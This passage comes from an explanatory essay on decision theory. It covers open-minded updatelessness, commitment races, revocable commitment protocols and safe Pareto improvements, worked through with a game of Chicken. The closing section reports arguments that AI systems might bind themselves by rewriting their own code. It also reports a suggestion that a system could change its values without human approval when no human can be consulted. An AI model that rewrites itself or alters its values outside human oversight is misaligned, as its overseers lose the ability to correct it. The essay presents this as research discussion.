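If the third letter of Alice's policy is d, a normal predictor swerves and cannot exploit her, but her expected utility is at most −10p. If it is s, her expected utility is −1, but a normal predictor exploits her. When p is above 1/10, only the policies ending in s are ex ante optimal, so no pure policy is both ex ante optimal and safe from exploitation by a normal predictor. When p is below 1/10, ddd is both.

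The conflict arises in other games under similar conditions. An opponent must be able to make the player aware of a fact that changes her mind in his favour. Changing her mind must hurt her against that opponent but still be the best policy over all the situations she might have been in.

Macé and colleagues prefer the ex ante optimal rule and think the alternative gives too much weight to avoiding exploitation. The payoffs support them, because the −1 that Alice expects from dds already includes everything she loses to normal predictors. Rejecting dds because it is exploitable would count that loss twice.

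Randomising removes much of the conflict. As before, Alice can respond to a dare by daring slightly more than one time in ten, which deters a normal predictor who foresees the odds but not the outcome. He swerves, so she never reaches h3 with him and he cannot exploit her. With a prior of 0.3, she also does better this way than with either pure policy. The unexploitable rule permits randomising because a random threat would also have given her 0 when she thought every predictor was normal.

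The two aims then conflict only if p is above 10/19, where giving way for certain is better than making even a small threat. If the predictor can foresee the outcome of the random device, randomising does not help, and the conflict again begins at p = 1/10.

### When the new prior is wrong

The ex ante optimal policy can perform poorly if the prior is inaccurate. Suppose Alice uses the principle of indifference and gives the crazy type a prior of 1/2, but only 2 percent of predictors are crazy. She expects −5 from ddd, so she chooses dds and gets −1 in every race. With ddd she would have averaged −0.2. A closed-minded Alice, who ignored the crazy type entirely, would have done better than one who overestimated its probability.

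She may not discover her mistake through experience. Both types dare against dds, so she never learns that 98 percent of her opponents would have swerved if she had been ready to crash.

She could choose a policy that tests her prior. Suppose she thinks the share of crazy drivers is equally likely to be 2 percent or 98 percent, and she will race 1,000 drivers once each. She could dare in the first ten races, then keep daring if fewer than half of those opponents dared and give way otherwise. She would lose about 200 units if the true share is 2 percent and about 1,088 if it is 98 percent, for an average of 644. If she always gave way, she would lose 1,000. This policy is fully updateless because she chooses it using her prior, which already allows for what she might find.

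A random threat, daring one time in ten after a dare, also protects her. With a prior of 1/2 she expects −0.95 from it, slightly better than −1, so she should prefer it to dds. If only 2 percent of drivers are crazy, she will lose less than 0.04 per race with this threat. These figures are calculations from the driving payoffs, not published results.

### Does the power to revise give up value?

In the online discussion of the proposal, one participant objects that any way of revoking a commitment gives up value, because a normal opponent will dare against someone who might back out. On this view, Alice should weigh the opponent types by her current probabilities and commit if that looks best. She has no reason to plan for a later change of mind, because if she expected to think crazy opponents more likely tomorrow, she should already think them more likely today.

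Nobody can coherently expect her own estimate to rise, but Alice has no estimate for the crazy type until she thinks of it, and the rules concern what she should do after that. A catch-all hypothesis could make her more cautious beforehand, but it would not settle whether she should dare at h3.

If her prior is below 1/10, the ex ante optimal rule is to dare anyway, and a perfect predictor foresees that she will, so she loses nothing by being free to revise. If her prior is above 1/10, she gains more by revising against crazy predictors than she loses against normal ones.

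The objection is stronger if the opponent cannot see that far into Alice's reasoning. An ordinary bargainer may notice only that she is willing to reconsider, and hold out in the hope that she will. She then loses by being open-minded even when she would not have changed her plan.

### Opponents who choose what she thinks of

Another participant, who had written an earlier post on commitment races, suspects that open-minded players will still race to influence one another. Alice may refuse to update on a threat, but the threat can make her aware of a type of opponent she had not considered. If she then revises her prior and gives in, opponents have a reason to threaten her. They also have a reason to adopt strange commitments early, because others will adjust their priors to allow for them. The participant asks why this is any less objectionable than ordinary exploitation, in which someone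 threatens a person known to yield.

Defenders of the proposal reply that Alice is no worse off than if she had known about crazy predictors from the start. With a prior of 0.3, she would then have chosen ds, and normal predictors would still have dared against her. An opponent who makes her aware of the crazy type only leads her to the policy she would have wanted anyway.

The reply depends on Alice leaving the predictor's dare out of her new prior. If she does, and puts the probability that he is a crazy type at 5 percent, a normal predictor gains nothing by making her think of crazy types, because she will still dare and he will crash. But if she counts his dare as evidence that he is crazy, he can frighten her whenever he likes. The participant concedes that changing someone's reconstructed prior is probably harder than changing their beliefs after an observation, but doubts that this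 fully solves the problem.

Opponents can also choose which possibilities to mention. Suppose 20 percent of drivers dare whatever Alice's policy is, but three-quarters of these would pull aside at the last moment if she held her course. If she thought of both groups, she would put the chance of a crash at 5 percent and dare. If she thinks only of drivers who never give way, and puts them at 20 percent, she will swerve. A normal predictor therefore has an incentive to mention the drivers who never give way but not those who pull aside, which makes her more aware but leaves her with a worse policy. The defenders' reply works for a player who ends up aware of everything relevant, but a player who learns of only some of the relevant possibilities may be worse off than one who learns of none.

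### Learning and strategic strength

In *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems*, Soto (2024) argues that a player cannot have all the benefits of learning and all the benefits of commitment. If Alice's action depends on what she learns about her opponent, he can control it by choosing what she learns, but if she commits before learning, she may act on foolish beliefs. Learning everything first and then deciding which information to use doesn't avoid the problem, because that decision would depend on everything she had learned. On Soto's view, open-minded updatelessness leaves this trade-off in place and only helps a player look for partial commitments that seem safe given what she knows now.

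An updateless player need not fear observations that her plan covers, because she reacts to them as her earlier self would have wanted. An Alice who follows dd can watch the predictor dare without being tempted to change her policy. But she had no wishes about crazy predictors before she thought of them, so she has to reconstruct what she would have wanted, and she faces the trade-off again when she chooses how to do that.

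Another reply is that an open-minded player can take the danger into account. If she has a specific reason to expect that others will punish her for revising, following the rule may itself require her to stop. Without such a reason, it seems arbitrary to assume that revising will harm her. This is a reasonable defence of the rule as a standard for judging policies, but it does not help her recognise, before she has a thought, whether an opponent would want her to have it.

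Soto also compares strict updatelessness to staking everything on one's prior. If Alice always gives way to a dare, she loses at most 1 unit in any race, while with dd she risks losing 10. Gamblers who limit their stakes tend to survive longer than those who maximise their expected winnings, so updateful players may outlast updateless ones in a long competition. But updateful players may also lose most of what they have to opponents who know they give way, and Soto leaves open which effect is larger.

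### Learning which prior to endorse

Under the rules so far, a player revises her prior mainly because she has thought of a new hypothesis. In *A Defense of Open-Minded Updatelessness*, Demski (2024) gives the broader reason that a player may still be learning which prior she should use.

The argument starts from counterfactual mugging, a puzzle in which Omega, an honest and reliable predictor, tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, Omega asks Alice for $100. If it lands heads, Omega gives her $10,000, but only if it predicts that she would have paid on tails. Before the toss, a policy of paying has an expected value of $4,950 (half of $10,000 minus half of $100). An updateless Alice therefore pays after seeing tails, while an updateful one refuses.

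In Demski's version, Omega comes back every week and asks Alice for another $100 because of the same coin toss. If the coin had landed heads, Omega would have given her $10,000 every week. The calculation is the same each time, so an updateless Alice pays forever if she can afford it and values each dollar equally. After a hundred weeks, she has given away $10,000 for the sake of a world where the coin landed differently. She would be in a similar position if she raced the same crazy predictor 100 times and kept crashing because of what a normal one would have done.

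Demski expects readers to feel less and less willing to pay as the weeks pass, especially if Omega uses a binary digit of π instead of a coin. One reader objects that this is a single mugging with a recurring payment, so someone who would pay once has no new reason to stop. Demski concedes that the example mostly persuades people who already share the intuition, and finds another example, Lizard World, more convincing.

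Suppose Alice's prior gives her a 50 percent chance of being in Lizard World instead of on Earth. The lizards value updateful behaviour for its own sake and reward anyone whose policy is updateful everywhere, including on Earth. If the reward is large enough, an updateless Alice will refuse Omega's offer on Earth even though she can see that she is there, because her policy still gives weight to a possibility she has ruled out.

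Chicken has the same problem. Suppose Alice thinks there is a 1 percent chance that an eccentric will pay 1,000 units to anyone whose policy is to give way. Under her prior, ds is worth −1 plus an expected 10 from the eccentric, or 9 units, while dd is worth 0 if every predictor is normal. If she then learns that there is no eccentric, she still gives way to every predictor, because she follows the policy that was best under her prior.

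One objection is that an ordinary Bayesian can have strange beliefs too, and might avoid apples for life because they expect a god to reward them for it after death. Demski replies that evidence can lower an updateful player's probability for such a god, while an updateless player's choices continue to depend on the prior probability she gave it. Another reader suggests that worlds that reward a policy might cancel out those that punish it. Demski admits overstating the problem but doubts that everything would cancel, since a broad prior contains many odd possibilities and nothing ensures that they balance.

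One possible remedy is a condition Demski calls eventual learning. The player is updateless, but she judges her policies by a prior that includes her older observations and eventually comes to include each new one. She would pay Omega for some weeks and then stop, and she would eventually stop trying to please the eccentric. Demski offers the condition to show what strict updatelessness lacks, and does not claim that every rational agent must satisfy it.

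A critic can object that an agent must trust its own prior, since that is its best description of the world. Demski answers with the example of designers who want an artificial intelligence to use the prior that humans have, and who have narrowed this down to two candidates. The designers cannot tell which is right, but the machine will be able to. They would want it to find out and use the right one, even though strict updatelessness would require it to act forever on an even mixture of the two. People are in the same position, because they are also unsure which prior they would endorse on reflection.

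Alice might decide, without any new type occurring to her, that the principle of indifference is a poor guide to drivers and that 2 percent is a better prior than 1/2. Under the wider rule, she can then switch from dds to ddd. Macé and colleagues are sympathetic to this kind of revision, since they also want players to be able to revisit commitments when they discover better principles for setting priors.

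But if Alice's view of the right prior can change with what she sees, an opponent can try to change it, and she has no general method for telling safe revisions from unsafe ones. A review published with the essay under its other title, *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT*, concludes that nobody can both learn and be perfectly updateless. The reviewer proposes being updateless about physical facts while learning from logic and mathematics. Alice would then keep her prior about drivers after seeing a dare but accept the result of a calculation about them. It is unclear whether the thought of a crazy predictor counts as physical or logical, because she came to it by observing a car but could have reached it by reflection.

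### Bargaining between hypotheses

Demski also suggests that a player's hypotheses could bargain with each other, so that no possible world can demand unlimited sacrifices from another. Suppose Omega visits five times and Alice has $500. She chooses how often to pay by multiplying her final wealth in the two worlds, as in the Nash bargaining solution when disagreement leaves both sides with nothing:

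| Times she pays | Wealth if heads | Wealth if tails | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $500 | $500 | 250,000 |
| 1 | $10,500 | $400 | 4,200,000 |
| 2 | $20,500 | $300 | 6,150,000 |
| 3 | $30,500 | $200 | 6,100,000 |
| 4 | $40,500 | $100 | 4,050,000 |
| 5 | $50,500 | $0 | 0 |

Paying twice is best, because she gets some of the benefit of being updateless without ruining herself in the actual world. If she had maximized only expected wealth, she would have paid all five times.

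Demski (2025), in *Geometric UDT*, turns this into a general proposal. The player divides her prior into hypotheses and takes the updateful policy as the fallback, meaning what happens if the hypotheses cannot agree. She then chooses the policy σ that maximises the product of the gains over the fallback σ₀:

∏ᵢ (Uᵢ(σ) − Uᵢ(σ₀))

Here Uᵢ is the expected utility according to hypothesis i. Under every hypothesis, it must be at least as high as the expected utility of the fallback. A reader points out that the formula would fail without this condition, because two losses multiplied together give a positive number.

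Demski's main example is a machine that must learn whether humans value puppies or rainbows. Each is equally likely, and filling the universe with the right one is worth 90 for puppies or 100 for rainbows. If each hypothesis assigns value only to what happens in the world where it is true, the best policy is to learn which one humans value and make it, for an average of 95. But suppose each hypothesis also assigns value to what the machine would have done in the other world. Always making rainbows is then worth 200 if humans value rainbows and nothing if they value puppies, an average of 100. Making the right thing in each world still averages 95, so a strictly updateless machine makes rainbows even when it can see that humans want puppies. The bargaining rule prohibits always making rainbows, because the puppy hypothesis would lose the 90 that the fallback guarantees it.

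One reader thinks the machine should produce rainbows. If each hypothesis about human values really assigns the same value to being satisfied in one world as in another, the machine might as well produce whichever is easier to make. Demski replies that this would be an avoidable disaster if humans in fact value puppies. They disagree about whether to maximise expected value under one's stated uncertainty or to secure a minimum for one's true values, whatever they are.

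The same rule would make Alice cautious in Chicken, though this application is calculated from the payoffs and does not come from Demski. Suppose she cannot decide whether her prior for the crazy type should be 2 percent or 15 percent. If she averages the two equally, she gets 8.5 percent and chooses ddd. Under the rule, her fallback is to give way, which is worth −1 under either prior. Because ddd is worth −1.5 under the 15 percent prior, the rule excludes it, and she gives way if she can choose only pure policies. The rule would allow a threat to dare one time in ten, which is worth more than −1 under both priors.

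The result also depends on which hypotheses she uses. If the bargaining is between "he is normal" and "he is crazy", any threat does worse than the fallback when he is crazy, so she would have to give way even if only one predictor in a million were crazy. Demski suggests weighting each hypothesis by its probability. This makes the outcome depend less on how she divides her prior, but any policy that does worse than the fallback under one hypothesis is still ruled out, whatever the weights.

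Demski acknowledges a related weakness. If two hypotheses are exactly opposed, any gain for one is a loss for the other, so the product of gains is zero for every permitted policy. When the set of hypotheses is very broad, every hypothesis may have an exact opposite, and then no policy improves on the fallback for all of them. Demski suggests that agreement among a large enough coalition might suffice.

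### When to stop being open-minded

A player who has been open-minded so far may have reason to bind herself to her current policy from now on. Macé and colleagues think she has such a reason only if at least one of three things is true: reconsidering takes too much computation, she expects it to lead her to beliefs or preferences she does not now endorse, or others respond differently to a player who will not reconsider.

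Fear is one bad influence on Alice's beliefs. Suppose she has thought calmly about crazy predictors and given them a probability of 5 percent, but knows that the sight of an oncoming car will make her think of more kinds of reckless driver and overestimate the probability of each. She would then swerve. By her present prior, swerving is worth −1 and keeping to her policy of daring is worth −0.5, so she should commit before the race to not revising her policy during it.

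She might also want to be easier to predict. Suppose normal predictors are right 99 percent of the time about a closed-minded driver, whose policy is simple, but only 85 percent of the time about an open-minded one. Against them, she expects −0.1 if she is closed-minded and dares. If she is open-minded, the best she can do is give way, with an expected payoff of −0.85. She therefore does better by closing her mind if crazy predictors make up less than about 7.7 percent of opponents. She would gain nothing this way against the perfect predictor in the original game, since he foresees an open-minded policy just as well.

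Alice can make these comparisons only because she already has some idea of what she might come to believe. Macé and colleagues note that a full treatment would have to model a player's beliefs about her own future awareness, which their framework does not include. Before she thought of crazy predictors, Alice would have seen no risk in closing her mind, because she had not considered the only opponents against whom doing so is dangerous.

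## Committing early and leaving room for the unforeseen

A player who has not yet thought of crazy opponents may have a strong incentive to commit quickly. If she thinks for another hour, she might realize that such opponents are possible, but her opponent could use that hour to commit first.

### Commitment races

*The Commitment Races problem* (Kokotajlo, 2019) describes what can happen when everyone responds to this incentive. The argument concerns agents who choose only by the expected consequences of their actions and ignore how their options came about. Such an agent will threaten anyone who is likely to give in without retaliating. It will also give in to credible threats, unless it worries enough about its reputation. When two of these agents meet, the one who commits first can largely control what the other does.

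Suppose two drivers who cannot predict each other must each decide whether to immediately commit to daring or to think first. A driver who thinks first will notice the other's commitment and give way. If both think first, they toss a coin for the right of way.

| | Opponent thinks first | Opponent binds himself at once |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice thinks first** | −1/2, −1/2 | −1, 0 |
| **Alice binds herself at once** | 0, −1 | −10, −10 |

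The race to commit has the same structure as the original game of Chicken, but it takes place earlier, when the players know less, so it does not settle who gives way. Kokotajlo compares the situation to the centipede game, in which two players take turns choosing whether to end the game by taking the larger part of a growing sum or to let the sum grow. Both would gain by waiting, but each has a reason to stop before the other does.

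Which agent is first in this race depends on what each has learned about the others when it chooses, not on the clock. Each agent learns about the others in its own order and gives way to the commitments it has learned of by then. Suppose Alice works out on Monday that her opponent will bind himself on Friday whatever she does, so she decides to swerve. His commitment comes first because she took account of it and he took no account of hers. If two drivers instead bind themselves to drive straight a week apart, and neither has learned anything about the other, neither is first, and they will crash just as they would if they had committed at the same moment.

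Commitments meant only for protection can also conflict. In one of Kokotajlo's examples, two artificial agents each bind themselves to punish bullies. One counts as bullying any demand for more than the Nash bargaining solution gives, while the other applies the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution. Many years later they meet, discover the difference and end up in an all-out war. In the earlier division of 10 units, the two standards differed by only 1 unit. Either agent could have allowed for the difference if it had thought of the other's standard before binding itself.

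Kokotajlo argues that even a capable agent may not see this coming, because the incentive to be early pushes agents to commit before they are wise enough to foresee it. The strength of this argument depends on how much an agent loses by waiting. Becoming updateless amounts to making many commitments at once, so agents face the same pressure to do it early. Kokotajlo resolved to be updateless when he first heard of the idea, and was later glad that the resolution was not binding.

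### Thinking about the opponent

In Soto's view, the trade-off between learning and commitment arises even before Alice observes anything, because thinking about her opponent is a kind of learning. Working out what he will probably do is a rough way of simulating him, and she learns something about his choice even by considering his basic incentives.

Suppose she has a vague impression that 3 percent of opponents have bound themselves to dare. She can bind herself at once, or study her opponent and give way if she finds that he is bound. Her expected payoffs, calculated from the driving game, are:

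| | Bind herself at once | Study him first |
|---|---|---|
| His choice does not depend on hers | −0.3 | −0.03 |
| He foresees her choice and responds to it | −0.3 | −1 |

In the first row, studying him lets her avoid three crashes in a hundred races. In the second row, he commits himself because he knows she will notice.

If her opponent has the same vague impression of her and reasons the same way, both commit at once and crash. Their estimates of 3 percent were wrong because they left out the reasoning both drivers were about to do. Soto thinks this could happen to very intelligent agents too, since their opponents may be equally intelligent and therefore hard to understand. But both sides must start out confident that the other will yield, and Soto is unsure how common such priors are.

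Eliezer Yudkowsky, who devised a related approach called timeless decision theory, rejected this picture in a reply to Soto. He argued that an updateless agent should never need to stay ignorant unless someone accepts a loss to punish it for having learned something. Soto agreed that information does not harm an agent that keeps to its policy. But Alice has to decide in advance which facts her choice should depend on, using a prior she formed when she knew little. Players with different priors may decide this differently and collide.

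Yudkowsky has also suggested a response to opponents who try to win by committing first. Suppose the opponent demands 6 of the 10 units and Alice thinks that 5 is fair. She should accept with a probability slightly below 5/6, so that he expects slightly less than 5 and would have done better to ask for 5. Committing earlier does not help him, because her probability of accepting depends only on his demand. Against someone who would demand 6 regardless, she averages about 3.3 units instead of the 4 she would get by always accepting. If everyone else responds to her policy by demanding 5, the policy is better than always accepting as long as fewer than 60 percent of opponents would demand 6 regardless.

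This limits the damage but does not remove the disagreement about fairness. An opponent who sincerely thinks he is owed 6 will keep demanding it, and the talks will fail about one time in six. He could also punish Alice for her idea of fairness, refusing her more often the further it is from his own. Yudkowsky has acknowledged a structural problem here that he does not know how to resolve, and that he was describing properties a solution should have.

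Wei Dai, who first described updateless decision theory, is less confident that a good solution exists even in theory. He had thought about the problem on and off since 2009 without making much progress. He suggests the answer might just be that everyone tries to win the races as cleverly as possible, or a messy mixture of racing and cooperation. His post *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever* (2023) lists commitment races among the open problems because they extend into logical time, the order in which agents work out facts by reasoning. To be updateless in logical time, an agent would have to set aside conclusions it had reached by reasoning alone, and it is unclear how to make the most obvious version of this work.

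### Reserving probability for unknown types

Even without a general solution, Alice can prepare for types of opponent she has not thought of by reserving some probability, k, for a catch-all covering every type not on her list. Let c be the share of these unlisted opponents who would dare whatever her policy. Suppose that everyone else responds to her policy as a normal predictor does. On average, she then loses 10kc with dd and 1 with ds, so she should dare only if kc is below 1/10.

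| Probability of the catch-all (k) | Daring pays if the stubborn share (c) is |
|---|---|
| 5 percent | anything |
| 20 percent | below 50 percent |
| 50 percent | below 20 percent |

If her list also includes the ordinary crazy type, at 5 percent, only 5 percent is left for kc. With k at 20 percent, c then has to be below 25 percent. The limit also falls if some unlisted opponents are timid.

Alice can use past surprises to estimate how opponents she cannot describe would behave. If 6 of the 20 past opponents whose types she had not expected refused to yield to anything, she might put c at 30 percent. This estimate is probably too high, because she is more likely to notice that an opponent is unusual if he refuses to yield.

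If her opponents can foresee only the odds, she could avoid estimating c by threatening to dare at random, slightly more than one time in ten. She does better with this threat than by giving way as long as fewer than 10/19 of opponents are stubborn, so if k is below 10/19, the threat is better whatever the value of c.

In 2017, Karni and Vierø extended their theory to people who know they may be unaware of something. Such a person assigns a probability to encountering the unknown and also has an attitude towards it, which may be fear or excitement. The calculation with k and c leaves out this attitude, since it uses the usual loss of 10 units for a clash with an unlisted opponent. If Alice thought she would lose 20 units in such a clash, she should dare only if kc was below 1/20.

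### Waiting before committing

A catch-all can also give Alice a reason to wait. Suppose she expects to learn, after a day's thought, whether 2 percent or 14 percent of opponents are crazy, and she considers the two equally likely. If she binds herself to dd now, her expected payoff is −0.8. If she waits, she can choose dd if the figure is 2 percent and ds if it is 14 percent, for an average of −0.6. But her opponent may bind himself in the meantime, leaving her with −1. If the probability of this is w, her expected payoff from waiting is −0.6 − 0.4w, so waiting is better if w is below one half.

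If Alice thinks every opponent is normal, she sees no reason to wait even a minute before committing. She therefore has the least motive to think further when doing so would teach her the most.

*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025; ASI stands for artificial superintelligence) argues that an agent must commit before it examines the other side's commitments, but can first think about everything else for as long as it likes. This is plausible if each side can learn about the other only by deliberately running a detailed simulation. The author later became less certain, because an agent that thinks for a long time may imagine its opponent accurately without intending to.

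### Commitments that can be withdrawn

The players could also commit quickly but keep the right to change their minds for a while. In a proposed protocol called Boomerang, everyone makes commitments through a shared registry that records when each one arrived. The name refers to a steering wheel that flies back to the driver who threw it out. The main rules are:

1. Each commitment stays tentative for a fixed period, which nobody can shorten.
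2. Before the period ends, the player submits a sealed decision to keep or withdraw the commitment, and then reveals it afterwards. Anyone who learns the decision early can cancel the commitment, so showing it to an opponent is risky.
3. A player's decision may depend on another player's only if the other player's period ends first.

Suppose the period is one minute. Alice commits to dare one second after the race starts, and her opponent does the same a second later, before he has heard about her commitment. With ordinary commitments they would crash. Here he has time to learn that she committed first, and can submit a decision to withdraw if she does not. She keeps her commitment and he swerves, so he loses 1 unit instead of 10. An additional rule lets him offer her an arrangement that is better for both, such as one with a payment. The arrangement takes effect only if she withdraws too.

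The tentative period also gives Alice time to think of something new. If she thinks of the crazy type and gives it a prior of 30 percent, she can withdraw and raise her expected payoff from −3 to −1. The seal hides her decision from ordinary opponents but not from a predictor, who foresees whether she will withdraw. Against a predictor, she is in the same position as an open-minded player with no registry.

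A critic of the protocol objects that the first player to commit would rather make an irrevocable commitment outside the registry. The protocol's defenders reply that she loses nothing by using the registry, because her commitment becomes final before her opponent has to decide. This is true if both players use the registry. But a player who commits irrevocably outside it could defeat even an opponent who registered first, as long as he hears about her commitment in time to withdraw.

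If both drivers rush to register and each is equally likely to be first, each has an expected payoff of −1/2. A driver who commits outside the registry gets 0. To keep both drivers in the registry, committing outside must therefore reduce a driver's payoff by at least 1/2 a unit more than registering does. Large groups of players could perhaps agree to penalise outside commitments. They would also have to stop players from publicly announcing a decision and hiring a reliable agent to seal it, since that would make the decision credible before the period ended.

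### Commitments with exceptions

Alice could instead build an exception into her own commitment. *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (DiGiovanni, 2026), written for the Center on Long-Term Risk, discusses this option using a case where two agents each bind a successor to demand 60 percent of a resource before either can verify what the other has done. Each could avoid a clash by promising to drop the demand if it finds the other has made an incompatible commitment. But an opponent who sees this exception can exploit it by making a high demand, so both agents may prefer to commit unconditionally.

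In Chicken, a promise to dare unless the opponent has committed to daring is another form of ds. A normal opponent who knows about the promise commits to daring, and Alice gets −1.

A narrower exception is harder to exploit. Alice could yield only to opponents who committed before they knew anything about her policy, since her exception cannot have encouraged them to commit. If 20 percent of opponents are like this and the rest would yield to a firm threat, she expects −2 from dd, −1 from ds and −0.2 from the narrower policy.

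This exception is a possibly fatal flaw in the argument of *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, as its author came to see. If it is better to yield to opponents who committed in ignorance, then opponents who commit in ignorance will win, and the race may start again. Alice also has to find out what her opponent knew when he committed. If normal opponents can convince her that they knew nothing, she gets −1 again.

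Conditional commitments are more useful when both players make the same one. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, an agent can promise to cooperate if and only if the other is committed to the same strategy. An opponent who makes a high demand instead gains nothing, because they haven't met the condition. In Chicken, the drivers would first have to agree on which arrangement to commit to, and each may hold out for a better one.

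### Making a crash less costly

If players cannot rule out incompatible commitments, they can still try to reduce the damage. A Pareto improvement makes at least one player better off and nobody worse off. Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer introduced the idea of a safe Pareto improvement in *Safe Pareto improvements for delegated game playing* (2022). It changes how the players bargain so that everyone does at least as well as before, whatever strategies they were going to use. If f turns each combination of original strategies π into a new combination, then

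Uᵢ(f(π)) ≥ Uᵢ(π)

for every player i and every combination π under consideration. In Oesterheld and Conitzer's setting, the players leave the bargaining to representatives and have no probabilities for how these representatives will play. They can nevertheless instruct the representatives to play a modified game that leads to better outcomes for everyone.

Suppose both drivers add padding to their cars, so that each loses 2 units in a crash instead of 10. If they dare or swerve exactly as they would have without the padding, every crash is less harmful and no other outcome is worse. The drivers do not have to agree about who should give way, which is an advantage over proposals that depend on a shared idea of fairness.

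A surrogate goal can have a similar effect. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements* lists work on this idea by Tobias Baumann from 2017 onwards. Suppose someone threatens to wreck Alice's car unless she pays. If she became just as willing to pay to protect a worthless model car, he could threaten the model instead. He would get paid as often as before, and if she refused, she would lose only the model. For this to work, carrying out the new threat must seem no worse to him than carrying out the old one.

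### Why demands must stay the same

These benefits depend on the players not becoming more aggressive. When a crash costs C units, Alice should dare if the probability of a crazy opponent is below 1/C. With padding, C falls from 10 to 2, so the threshold rises from 1/10 to 1/2. The table gives her expected payoff in three cases:

| Share of crazy predictors | No padding | Padding, same policy as before | Padding, free to change policy |
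|---|---|---|---|
| 5 percent | −0.5 (dare) | −0.1 (dare) | −0.1 (dare) |
| 30 percent | −1 (give way) | −1 (give way) | −0.6 (dare) |
| 60 percent | −1 (give way) | −1 (give way) | −1 (give way) |

When 30 percent of predictors are crazy, padding leads Alice to change her policy, which helps her but hurts her opponents. She dares instead of giving way to all of them, so normal predictors have to swerve and get −1 instead of 0. An opponent who expected this would refuse the padding.

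If neither driver can predict the other, padding can leave both worse off. In the mixed equilibrium, it raises each driver's probability of daring from 1/19 to 1/3. Crashes are milder, but they happen once in nine meetings instead of once in 361, so each driver's expected payoff falls from about −0.53 to about −0.67.

*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* proposes a remedy with the same weakness. Each party commits to a share of a pie and destroys part of the other's share if the claims overlap, destroying more when the overlap is larger. If both claim 51 percent, each ends up with 47 percent. Under the same rule, two claims of 60 percent would leave each party with 20 percent, which is 2 of the 10 units in the division game, instead of nothing. In the mixed equilibrium of that game, each party would then demand 6 units with probability 1/3 instead of 1/5, and would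 expect about 4.7 units instead of 4.8.

The Center on Long-Term Risk's agenda treats this as a form of moral hazard, the tendency to take more risks when protected from the consequences. Players will take part in a safe Pareto improvement only if doing so does not encourage the other side to demand more. The agenda offers two tentative ways of making this precise:

- **Participation independence.** A player makes the same demand whether or not the other side takes part.
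- **Foreknowledge independence.** A player's demand does not depend on whether they expect the other side to take part.

Suppose Alice thinks that 30 percent of opponents are crazy, expects them to have padding, and therefore decides to dare against everyone. She meets the first condition because she would also dare against an opponent without padding, but she fails the second because she would have given way if she had expected no padding. The agenda leaves open which condition opponents would require.

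### When players will agree to renegotiate

Each player must also want to take part. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and colleagues, 2024) studies games in which players submit computer programs that can read each other's code. A program that renegotiates starts with its usual demand. If the other program also renegotiates and their demands clash, each proposes outcomes that would be better for both players, and they switch to one if their proposals match.

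DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions about the players' beliefs, each player always prefers to use renegotiation. Under similar assumptions, each player also prefers to renegotiate at least far enough to secure the lowest payoff they could get in any efficient outcome, meaning one where nobody can do better without someone else doing worse. Renegotiation therefore guarantees everyone that payoff, but nothing more.

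In Chicken, every outcome except a crash is efficient, and the lowest payoff in any of them is −1, which a driver gets by giving way alone. Renegotiation would therefore replace a crash with an outcome that gives each driver at least −1. Promising a better result could encourage more clashes. If Alice were willing to turn a clash into both drivers swerving, at −1/2 each, an opponent who expected her to dare would dare as well, since giving way would bring him only −1. He would gain nothing by daring if a clash also brought him −1.

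Demands have to stay fixed here too. Once a clash is no worse than giving way, a driver who is free to change policy never has a reason to swerve. If both then dared every time, each would get −1, worse than the −10/19 they expect in the mixed equilibrium without renegotiation.

The guarantee can also be worthless. In Nash's demand game, one efficient division gives Alice nothing, which is what she would get if the talks failed. Renegotiation is more valuable when conflict, such as war, destroys things the parties were not bargaining over. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's agenda, players who refuse to take part may bargain more aggressively against those who do, but the Center is still examining the assumptions behind this result.

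This can help against an opponent who dares on principle or has bound himself to dare, but not against one who wants to crash, because for him a milder crash is not an improvement. Suppose 5 percent of opponents are crazy and half of these would accept the padding. With dd, Alice loses 0.3 on average instead of 0.5. She benefits even if she never thought of the crazy type, as long as she and her opponent agreed on the padding beforehand.

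### Artificial agents

Much of this literature is about artificial agents, which may find it easier than people to bind themselves. Kokotajlo argues that an artificial agent could make a drastic commitment by altering its own code, could more easily convince others that the commitment was real, and might be less restrained by concern for its reputation. Kokotajlo answers the objection that brutal threats and costly fights are rare in human society by pointing out that they still happen, especially where there is no authority to prevent them. The post does not claim that disastrous commitments are likely. In later discussion, Kokotajlo expected agents worth calling rational to handle commitment races well, but was not confident that the agents people build would do so.

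In its agenda, the Center on Long-Term Risk expects advanced AI systems to use safe Pareto improvements by default. It worries mainly that these systems, or the people in charge of them, might make an earlier decision that rules out such improvements. For example, developers might forbid a system to change its values without human approval. If a conflict then left no humans to ask, the system could not adopt a surrogate goal. The Center suggests allowing an exception for surrogate goals when the system cannot consult anyone.

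The agenda also includes tests of whether current models recommend commitments that would make such improvements impossible. *Evals for “SPI-incompatible” behavior and reasoning* (DiGiovanni, 2026) gives further guidance on how to run these tests. They may find clear failures in only a small fraction of high-stakes bargaining prompts, and it is uncertain how much they will reveal about later systems. Interventions based on them could also backfire by making a system delay commitments that would have helped prevent conflict.
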